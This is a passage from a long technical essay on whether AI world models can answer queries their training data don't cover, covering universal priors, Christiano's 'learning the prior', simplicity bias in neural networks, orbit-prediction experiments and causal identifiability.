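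Leike and Hutter exploit this gap by constructing a "dogmatic" prior. They pick any computable way of behaving and define a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then mix this world into an ordinary universal prior. While the agent conforms, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the weight of the punishing world never changes. In one version that weight is 99 per cent, and the agent will not deviate unless it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from conforming. The mixture is still a universal prior, and the theorems about prediction still apply to it. They calculate that a translator of at most 7 bits is enough to run the original computer's programs on the biased one.

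A system that only predicts learns from records of actions that people chose. If doctors never exceed a certain dose of a drug, the records cannot change the odds between "a higher dose is harmless" and "a higher dose kills". Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration would help their agent, but here exploration would mean giving somebody the higher dose.

A further difficulty is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. A real system would have to use a computable approximation, and Neth argues that the convergence theorem may not hold for such approximations. His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which takes any computable forecaster and generates a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the forecaster assigns the lower probability. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the forecaster assigns it a probability of zero. The theorem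 requires that two approximations rule out the same things, but each can rule out a sequence that the other allows. Without that condition, shared evidence may even move them towards complete disagreement. Developers could use only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then be making a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

### Looking for a natural language

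All this would matter less if one description language were objectively right. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find such a language. In his scheme, universal computers simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and he looked for a stable long-run share for each computer. No such distribution exists. One could instead require short translators to and from a reference computer, but someone would have to choose that computer.

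Averaging over all the languages doesn't remove the choice either, because any weighting of them amounts to choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over universal computers and shows that, if this prior includes all of them, the resulting class of priors is the same as the class from single computers.

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary part of the method.

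Defenders of the posterior can add that scientists also have to choose between theories that fit their data, and they extrapolate well anyway. Engineers calculated a spacecraft's path to the Moon before any craft had flown there, although infinitely many laws of motion fit every earlier measurement. A world model that starts with what scientists know might do the same. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* similarly proposes placing existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The sequence is then long from the start, so the choice of computer should have little effect on most predictions.

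This answer works well when existing knowledge bears on the query. To reverse a 20-bit bias, the added knowledge has to favour the right theory by a factor of about a million. Twenty independent findings would be enough if each were twice as probable under that theory as under the rival theory. The spacecraft's engineers had far more evidence than that, from centuries of observing planets and moons under the same laws. There may be no such findings for the first year of an unprecedented political arrangement, and experts who know the same facts often disagree.

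The success of science also shows only that good priors exist, not that description length in some programming language is one of them. Nobody has written down the prior that scientists use.

### Letting people supply the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to use that prior without writing it down. He starts with questions whose answers are known, such as forecasts from past years, and new questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on the first set and run it on the second. The network's answers then depend on a "somewhat strange" prior that comes from the details of training, which Christiano considers a safety problem.

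If there are few records and few new questions, a person can study the records and answer the questions without machine learning. If there are many new questions, people can answer a random sample of them, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and answer the rest. The network then handles only the kind of questions it was trained on, and people make the inference from the past to the future.

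The hard case is a set of records too large for anyone to study. Christiano's solution is to search for a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions and advice, that would let a person answer the recorded questions well. People judge how plausible Z is in itself and how probable each answer would be if Z were true. A network f learns to imitate their judgements about the answers, and the search looks for the Z with the highest value of

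log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over the recorded questions x and answers y

The first term is a human prior and the second measures fit to the data, so the sum has the same form as Bayes' rule. In the comments, Christiano compares the person to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to the program.

Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones some stand on grass. One possible set of instructions describes a husky as a big, furry dog that resembles a wolf, and another counts any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. Both fit the labelled photos equally well, so a network might learn either. Imitative generalisation favours the first because people find it far more plausible.

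Training starts with people rating possible instructions. They also label photos as if a given set of instructions were correct, and networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. A search then looks for the instructions with the best total score. People keep judging the new candidates the search reaches, so that the networks don't have to extrapolate. Finally, people use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photos, and another network learns from these labels to label the rest. Barnes notes that the procedure would carry out an exact Bayesian update if an ideal Bayesian reasoner replaced the people.

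The data can still outweigh the human prior. Suppose people consider the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, an advantage of 6.9 nats. Suppose 20 of the labelled huskies are blurred, and people give the correct label a probability of 0.6 when they use the wolf description and 0.9 when they use the snow rule. The snow rule gains 0.41 nats on each of these photos, or 8.1 in total, so it wins even though it will fail on photos taken on grass.

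Both researchers list serious obstacles. Christiano expects the search for Z to be harder than ordinary training, and the resulting forecasts might be no better than a person's. To improve on them, he would let Z grow to the size of a library, which people would use with the help of AI systems that break questions into parts or debate the answer in front of a human judge. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a network learns, for example about how proteins fold. Instead of text alone, she considers a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect, but mislabeling a snow detector as a "husky detector" would not worsen the fit to the records. She calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

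If the method worked, it would give queries the data don't cover a sensible target, namely what a person would conclude after learning everything in the records. But that target depends on human judgements of plausibility, which are vague and differ between people. Supporters of predictors make the same complaint about using human values as a training target.

Even with a perfect Z, the last network only imitates human answers, and training checks it only on a sample. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's post. If the network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool, a network that gives a catastrophic answer to a random one in every 10N questions has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that "you still only get a bound on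 average quality" and that rare failures need a separate remedy, but replied that without his method developers would not know which answers to the new questions were good, so they could not get the average right either. For a type of question that makes up one in a million of the new ones, this bound is as weak as the one log-loss gives for a flood with the same frequency.

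## The case that the learner's own bias fills the gap

Christiano wanted to replace a network's "somewhat strange" prior with a human one. Other researchers think the network's prior deserves more credit because, of the many models that fit their data, networks tend to learn simple ones. If the world also follows simple regularities, a simple model that fits the data has a good chance of being right where there is no data. Experiments support the claim about networks fairly well, but the claim about the world is much harder to test.

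### A preference for simple models

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) makes a strong case for the claim about networks. Wilson thinks a good learner should be able to represent almost any model but have a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some models that rules none out. His example is a high-order polynomial, a curve that can bend many times, with a larger penalty for each further bend. If the data lie on a straight line, infinitely many of these curves pass through every point, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data bend, the learner uses as many bends as it needs to fit them, despite the penalty.

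Unlike the straight-line taxi model, Wilson's learner would bend its line once the records included some long trips at the flat rate. Without such trips, it would predict the same wrong fare for a long trip as the straight-line model, because a straight line is the simplest curve through the short trips.

Wilson supports his view with a theorem. Take a model that compresses to K bits and has been through n independent training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

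error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If K is 10,000 bits, n is a million and δ is 1 per cent, the last term is 0.059, so the error rate on new cases is at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error. Such bounds can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

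This theorem assumes that new cases come from the same process as the training cases, so, like the bound on log-loss, it guarantees little about rare types of case. It helps explain why networks do well on new examples of familiar kinds. To extend that explanation to queries the records don't cover, one must also assume that the regularity used to compress the records continues beyond them.

### Random networks and simple functions

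Networks favour simple functions even before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers set the network's parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often the network computed each function.

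If all functions were equally probable, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all the frequent ones were simple. From a curve fitted to the counts, the researchers estimated that the probabilities of the functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. A bound from algorithmic information theory describes the pattern:

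P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. To estimate K(f), the researchers wrote the function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated pieces with references to earlier ones. If a is 1 and one function takes 80 bits more to describe than another, the upper limit on its probability is 2^80 (about 10^24) times lower.

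*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) explains that the bound requires the rule that turns parameters into functions to be simple, and many parameter settings to produce the same function. This redundancy favours simple functions. For example, a network computes "always answer no" whenever its last unit's threshold is high enough, almost regardless of the other parameters. A function without any pattern needs many parameters to have suitable values at once, so far fewer settings produce it.

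Valle Pérez and colleagues and the later *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) both point out that the formula gives only an upper limit, which a network with no bias could also satisfy. The evidence that networks are biased comes from the counts. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar link between probability and simplicity in a larger network that classified 1,000 photographs.

### Does the bias help with unseen inputs?

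Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias is what makes networks generalize. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples perfectly and differ only in their answers to the rest. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance. The ordinary network did much better than chance when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

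The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The altered network still fitted its training examples, but it made many more errors on unseen inputs when the true function was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are far more numerous, since the number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. In the ordinary network, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate as K increases, so the two effects cancel and simple functions as a group remain comparable in probability to complex ones. With a slightly weaker bias, the probability of each function falls too slowly to offset the growth in their number, so complex functions become more probable as a group.

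This is good evidence that a network's bias can supply correct answers that the loss doesn't determine. But the 64 missing combinations were chosen at random, so each had similar combinations among the training examples. A flood that never appears in a railway's records is missing systematically. Suppose one of the seven inputs records whether the line has flooded, and it is "no" in every training example. The simplest function that fits the data ignores this input, so the network's bias leads it to wrongly give flooded days the same forecast as ordinary ones.

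### What training adds

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. When many sets of parameters fit the data equally well, this procedure tends to reach some rather than others. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a road from two roadside thermometers, as w₁ times the first reading plus w₂ times the second. In the records, both readings always equal the road's temperature. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly, including 0.5 and 0.5, or 5 and −4. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by the same amount, so they end at 0.5 and 0.5.

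If the thermometers read 0 and 10 degrees, this model answers 5, while the model with weights 5 and −4 answers −40. Both have the same training loss. Gradient descent finds the more sensible one, but its answer is still wrong if one thermometer has broken.

In larger networks, gradient descent learns smooth, slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this finding alongside newer work that attributes the preference for simplicity to the network's design, especially the function each unit applies to its input. Wilson cites an experiment that supports the explanation based on design. Researchers drew parameters at random until they found a set with low loss, and these networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

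Mingard and colleagues likewise report that gradient descent finds each function about as often as randomly sampling networks and keeping only those that fit. A trained network is then roughly a single draw from a Bayesian posterior whose prior comes from the architecture. Bengio and colleagues instead want an average over all theories. In the dam example, a single draw would usually be the erosion theory, which gives 0.9, while the average is 0.81.

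It is still unclear how training produces this preference for simple functions in large networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents the preference as the modern statistical explanation for why networks generalize, but treats how architecture and training lead networks to such functions as a major open question.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model can predict the effects of a flood better if it represents floods in terms it also uses for recorded events. For example, if snow and fallen trees delayed trains by blocking the track, a model that represents "blocked track" as a single concept can use those records to predict delays when a flood blocks the track. This ability to handle a new combination of familiar parts is called compositional generalization.

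The learner's bias matters most in language, where many questions are new. Suppose a language has 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs. It can form 100 million sentences of the type "noun, verb, noun", and a table of their meanings would need an entry for each. A model that stores each word once needs only 1,100 entries and a rule for combining them. A learner that prefers short descriptions would therefore favour the second model, which also covers sentences that nobody has written. A language model could make sense of a new question in this way, such as whether closing every airport in January 2020 would have stopped the pandemic.

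A learner that reuses familiar parts can interpret a question about a new combination of them, but it will answer correctly only if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately. Suppose medical records cover patients who took neither of two drugs, only the first, or only the second. The risk of fainting is 1 per cent with neither drug, 3 per cent with the first and 4 per cent with the second. The simplest rule adds the effects and predicts 6 per cent for a patient who takes both. But if the second drug stops the liver from breaking down the first, the true risk could be 40 per cent. A model that includes this interaction fits the records equally well, but it needs an extra parameter, so a bias towards simplicity favours the additive rule.

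### Where simplicity misleads

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains much on its own. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor a computer can run corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor prefers what is simple by its own measure. The claim that networks prefer simple functions becomes informative only when someone measures simplicity independently of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for functions of seven inputs, where several measures gave similar results. Nobody has a comparable measure for rival theories about a dam or a pandemic, so anyone comparing the simplicity of those theories still faces the problem of choosing a description language.

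Simpler models are not always better, even when simplicity is measured in a fixed way. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the calculation each unit applies to its input. They trained networks with a flexible curve as the activation function and adjusted the curve to raise accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the adjusted functions were hardly better than the standard ones and sometimes looked almost the same. On regression tasks and many spreadsheet-like datasets, they improved accuracy by letting networks learn more complex models.

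Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers used trial and error to find designs that suit popular tasks. Trial and error needs held-out answers to show which design works. A query that the data don't cover comes with no held-out answer, so a bias that has worked well on photographs may be unsuitable for that query without anyone noticing.

The best-known failure is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy-to-use feature that only happens to accompany the right answer, such as the snow in Barnes's photographs of huskies. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) attributes this to the same simplicity bias, because gradient descent favours features that are easy to optimize whether or not they hold in a new environment.

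Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when this happens. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its data, which includes the description of the model itself:

total cost = length of the model + N × average excess loss per example

N is the number of training examples, and both terms are in bits. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. A rule based on water in the background takes 100 bits and has an excess loss of 0.1 bits per photo. A rule based on the bird's body takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per photo. A third rule also identifies where each photo was taken and takes into account which birds are common there. It takes 10,000 bits and has no excess loss.

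The theory predicts that a learner will use the background rule with fewer than 10,000 photos, the body rule with 10,000 to 900,000, and the rule that recognizes places with more than that. Only the body rule works reliably in a new place. More data therefore first improves the answers to queries the training data doesn't cover and later makes them worse, while the average loss keeps falling. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched features in the order it predicts.

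Their theory supports the idea that networks compress, but it also shows that the shortest description of the records may be the wrong model for situations outside them. Diverse records reduce this risk, because a shortcut that fails in some training environments has a higher loss.

### A test with planets

Johannes Kepler discovered in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems, such as calculating how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics.

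They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded a sequence of 1,000 observations from each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words. They then trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the true positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

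One cannot tell from accurate forecasts how the network would handle a different question. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed the inductive bias probe, which measures how a trained network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. The probe starts from a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

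The researchers created 100 small datasets with 100 examples each. The labels in each dataset came from a single randomly chosen linear function of the state. The researchers then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset and had all 100 copies label the same new inputs.

Many functions agree on 100 examples, so the probe compares the new labels across pairs of inputs rather than scoring whether they are correct. If the network extrapolates from the state, its copies should consistently give similar labels to two inputs with almost the same state, but not to inputs with very different states. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They plotted the network's level of agreement on each pair against the oracle's. A network that extrapolated like the oracle would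 produce points on a diagonal line.

The transformer's points were far from the diagonal. It often gave similar labels to orbits with very different states and different labels to orbits with nearly the same state.

### The law that the network recovered

Vafa and colleagues next trained the network to predict forces. When they gave it the orbits of our solar system and 1 per cent of the true force vectors, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, it learned the strength of the force from 9,000 simulated systems and from two labelled moments in each of 1,000 test systems. The researchers then applied symbolic regression to its predictions, searching for a short formula that reproduced them.

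In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of the network's predictions led to five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. An oracle that based each prediction on the two most similar labelled states led to Newton's law all five times.

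A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass, so its path alone does not reveal the force on it, and one might object that this made the task unfair. The two labelled moments from each test system reduce this problem by providing information about the masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions depend noticeably on the ratio of those masses. The probe's results were again poor, and in the recovered formula, the force fell off exponentially with distance.

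The original training data contained no forces, so log-loss on positions did not directly constrain the network's answers about them. The network was nearly perfect on covered queries but had not learned what it needed for a closely related uncovered one. The experiment also counts against the hope that a network will learn a compact law simply because it is compact. Newton's law describes ten million solar systems very briefly, and this network did not learn it in a form it could reuse.

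A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests what networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and their top predictions for the next move were almost always legal. When the researchers fine-tuned some of the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In the probe, all the networks tended to treat two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing such boards, but it may need to distinguish them to tell which player has more pieces.

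The original training still helped with new questions, even though it had not taught the transformer to extrapolate from the board as a whole. The researchers trained transformers to identify which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random parameters. This result favours a moderate version of the third position, that a learner's bias often improves answers outside the training task without making them dependable.

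### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits to particular design choices, the first of which is dividing space into bins. Neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but a network starts with unrelated random vectors for them and has to learn from data that they are close. Using the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its vector with a linear formula. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud, which makes it hard to calculate a distance and therefore a force.

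In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, they measured how this internal map depends on the amount of data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using exact coordinates instead of bins removes the need to learn a map, but small errors then grow when the network predicts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, until the simulated planet falls into its star or flies away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tested.

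These changes produced accurate orbits, but the network still did not learn Newton's mechanics. The remaining factor was the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which test whether a quantity can be calculated from the network's internal activity with a simple formula. With a context of 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

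Newton's laws explain why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt, the next position of a planet with mass m is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × F/m

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. A network given only the two latest positions has to compute that pull, or something equivalent, to predict well, while one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it.

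The ellipse-fitting network also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who compared the networks by their errors on ordinary orbits would therefore choose the one that represents the force less clearly.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism could handle cases strictly outside its training data, which they call "pink elephants", while a curve-fitter could handle only familiar cases. They may be right, but their linear probes do not test this. A probe can detect information about the force in the network without showing that the network would use it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues had criticized ordinary probes for this reason and refitted the network to new tasks instead.

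The network with the two-position context must also get one uncovered query wrong, which is to forecast the orbit of a planet around a much heavier star. All the planets in the reply's data orbit a star of the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is, so the network would give the same forecast from the same two positions whatever the star's mass. A hundred positions contain enough information to detect the difference, although a network trained only on stars of one mass might not use it.

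### What the simulations leave out

Both studies trained their networks only on simulated orbits. A large language model also learns from physics textbooks, engineering records and descriptions of falling objects, many of which support the same law. Vafa and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred facts from information scattered across their training data and used them in later tasks. A general world model's training data may therefore support representing forces much more strongly than orbits alone do.

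Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. In this test, the models did not reliably recognize a law they could certainly have stated. The result is weak evidence about later models, or about what the same models would have answered if asked for forces by name.

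The simulations are also easier than reality in that the researchers know the true law. The inductive bias probe needs a candidate world model to compare the network with, and nobody could supply the equivalent of masses, positions and velocities for an unprecedented political crisis.

The same difficulty affects how much the reply helps the third position. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that two successive positions are enough to determine the next in Newtonian mechanics. In their defence, the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is very general and includes nothing about gravity or the square of the distance. Physicists make the same assumption in many fields, so a developer could reasonably try it on a system whose laws are unknown.

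The result is good evidence that a modest, general bias can lead a network to quantities that the loss does not require. It is also evidence against relying on whatever bias a standard network has, since the standard choices led to bins without a reliable map and then to ellipses. Researchers had to change the design, and aiming for lower prediction error on ordinary orbits would not have led them to shorten the context.

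A developer who doesn't know the law could choose between designs by holding back entire conditions, for example by training on light stars and testing on heavy ones. This favors designs whose bias leads to correct predictions outside the training data, at least in the direction tested. The test requires records from the held-back conditions. For a new condition with no records, the developer has to judge which of the tested conditions it resembles, and a network that passed the test on heavy stars may still fail on a planet with two suns.

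## Whether data can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals

A query about an intervention can remain unanswered even when the records contain every relevant situation many times over. This differs from a gap such as the absence of floods in a railway's records, which one recorded flood would begin to fill. If the weather affects both the price and the sales at an ice-cream kiosk that has charged two prices, a thousand years of sales figures at each price may not be enough to determine what a price cut does. Whether any amount of observation can answer such a query is a mathematical question, and without further assumptions the answer is almost always no.

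### Structural causal models

The proofs use structural causal models (SCMs), a framework that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Like the theories that the Scientist AI weighs, an SCM has a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise, represented here by background variables. Brulé (2018), in *Causal programming*, compares the equals sign in these functions to assignment in a computer program. The equations a = F/m and m = F/a are algebraically equivalent, but only the first describes what happens when someone pushes an object harder, because pushing changes the object's acceleration and not its mass.

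An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. At the kiosk, do(price = low) removes the weather's influence on the price but not its influence on people's appetite for ice cream.

Pearl sorts queries into three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which x happened. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), and the third is counterfactuals. According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

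### Two wirings that observation cannot separate

Suppose an observer records two lights, X and Y, once a minute. A hidden fair coin U determines whether each is on or off. With common-cause wiring, the coin controls both lights directly, so X = U and Y = U. With chain wiring, the coin controls X and X controls Y, so X = U and Y = X.

Under either wiring, both lights are on in half of the minutes and off in the other half. The best possible forecaster has a log-loss of 0.693 nats per minute in both cases, and a longer record will never show which wiring is in place. If someone forces X on, Y is certain to come on under chain wiring, but under common-cause wiring it still follows the coin and is on with probability 1/2.

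With equal prior weights on the two wirings, a posterior like the Scientist AI's would give 0.75, which is wrong for both.

The record does exclude some answers. In the minutes when X was on anyway, forcing it on would have changed nothing, so what Y did in those minutes is already known. Let r be the unknown share of the X-off minutes in which Y would have been on if X had been on. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0) × r

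The first term is 1/2 and r can be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer lies between 1/2 and 1. The two wirings give the two ends of this range.

The width of the range is P(X = 0), the share of cases in which the action did not happen. If the action happened in 99 per cent of minutes, the range would be one percentage point wide, and observation would be enough for most purposes. If nobody has ever taken the action, the first term is zero and the range runs from 0 to 1. For example, if nobody has ever closed every airport, records can't rule out any answer about what closing them would do without further assumptions.

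### Two wirings that experiments cannot separate

Forcing X on a few times is enough to tell the first pair of wirings apart, but experiments cannot distinguish every pair. Suppose X instead follows its own visible fair coin, independent of U. With separate wiring, Y = U and X has no effect. With "exclusive or" (xor) wiring, Y is on when exactly one of X and U is on.

All four combinations of on and off are equally common under either wiring. Forcing either light on or off leaves the other on half the time, so every experiment on the lights has the same results under both wirings. The wirings differ on what would have happened in a particular minute when X was on and Y was off. With separate wiring, U must have been 0, and Y would have been off whether X was on or off. With xor wiring, U must have been 1, and Y would have been on if X had been off. The statement "Y would have been the same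 had X been different" therefore has probability 1 with separate wiring and 0 with xor wiring.

If X is a drug and Y is recovery, separate wiring describes a drug that does nothing. Xor wiring describes a drug that cures half of the patients and harms the other half, who would have recovered without it. In both cases, 50 per cent of patients in a randomized trial recover, with or without the drug. If a patient took the drug and did not recover, the drug caused this under xor wiring but not under separate wiring. Doctors could tell which wiring is correct if they discovered U and measured it, perhaps with a genetic test. They cannot tell by trying both options on one patient, because, as Brulé points out, a patient who gets the drug later is no longer in the same condition.

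### The causal hierarchy theorem

With their causal hierarchy theorem, published in a 2022 chapter, Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that such examples are typical. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) restates the theorem: for a model that answers association queries, one can always find a second model that gives the same answers to those queries but different answers to interventional ones. Similarly, for all but exceptional models, one can find a second model that gives the same answers to interventional queries but different answers to counterfactual ones.

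The higher level is "almost always" underdetermined in an exact mathematical sense. Each SCM, described by its probabilities, is a point in a space of possible models, and the exceptions have measure zero in that space. In the same sense, a dart thrown at random at a square almost never lands exactly on a given line.

The chain wiring is one of the exceptions between the upper two levels. Forcing X on always turns Y on and forcing X off always turns Y off, so experiments also determine what Y would have done otherwise. If the connection works only 99.9 per cent of the time in each direction, experiments no longer determine the exact share of minutes in which Y would follow X both ways, but they still limit it to between 0.998 and 0.999. The theorem is about whether the lower level determines an answer exactly, and an answer it doesn't determine may still vary too little to matter.

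Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the exceptions are also negligible in a topological sense, which implies that no statistical test could ever confirm that a system is one of them. Any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual answers from experiments in general therefore cannot be verified statistically, even by someone who knows the order in which the variables take their values. An engineer may still know how the lights are wired from having built them, rather than from statistics about when they are on.

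*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a casino where experimental results can mislead. The casino has three slot machines and predicts from each customer's mood which one the customer will choose. It gives that machine a 0.4 chance of winning, the next one up 0.6 and the next one down 0.2, counting in a circle. Customers who choose their machine therefore win 40 per cent of the time. Customers assigned a machine at random also win 40 per cent of the time, because the three chances average 0.4. Every customer who chose a machine would have had a 0.6 chance on the next one up, but an analyst who saw only the two equal rates might conclude that no hidden factor links choices to winnings. An experimenter could discover the link by asking customers which machine they want before assigning one, but no similar method can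 reveal how a single patient would fare both with and without a treatment.

### Why a larger network does not help

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a neural network trained on observations need not learn the true causal model, even if it is large enough to approximate practically any function. The paper defines a neural causal model as an SCM whose functions are neural networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. For every SCM, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. But the hierarchy theorem applies to neural causal models too, so training one on observations almost never guarantees correct answers about interventions.

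The two results are compatible because a model class flexible enough to contain the chain wiring also contains the common-cause wiring. Adding layers brings in more models that fit the record and rules none out. Ruling models out takes an assumption, which Xia and colleagues supply as a causal diagram. The diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a dashed, two-headed arrow between variables that may share hidden causes. It does not specify the functions. If the diagram has only an arrow from X to Y, it excludes the common-cause wiring, and the record then implies that forcing X on turns Y on. If it also has a dashed arrow between X and Y, both wirings remain possible.

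For more complicated diagrams, it is hard to see whether the data settle a query. Xia and colleagues therefore train two copies of the network. Both learn to fit the observations, but one has an extra reward for raising the answer to the query and the other for lowering it:

loss of the first copy = average log-loss − λ ln P(y | do(x))

loss of the second copy = average log-loss − λ ln [1 − P(y | do(x))]

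The weight λ starts high and shrinks during training, so both copies must fit the data by the end. If they then give the same answer, the query is identifiable, meaning that every model that fits the data and the diagram gives that answer. On the lights with a dashed arrow, the copies' answers would end near 1 and 1/2. With perfect training, the method never misclassifies a query. Training is imperfect in practice, so the researchers count answers as equal if they differ by less than a chosen threshold. Simulations on eight small diagrams, four with an identifiable effect, supported the method.

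This method shows how far the answers of equally good models can differ, which log-loss does not. But it needs the causal diagram, and nobody has drawn one that covers everything a language model might have to answer questions about. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, acknowledge that diagrams are hard to specify when there are many variables, that training becomes harder at that scale, and that raw images and text do not come divided into causal variables.

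### Assumptions that make a query answerable

Random assignment is the assumption that people trust most. If the kiosk's owner sets the price each morning by tossing a coin, she knows that the weather cannot influence the price, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x).

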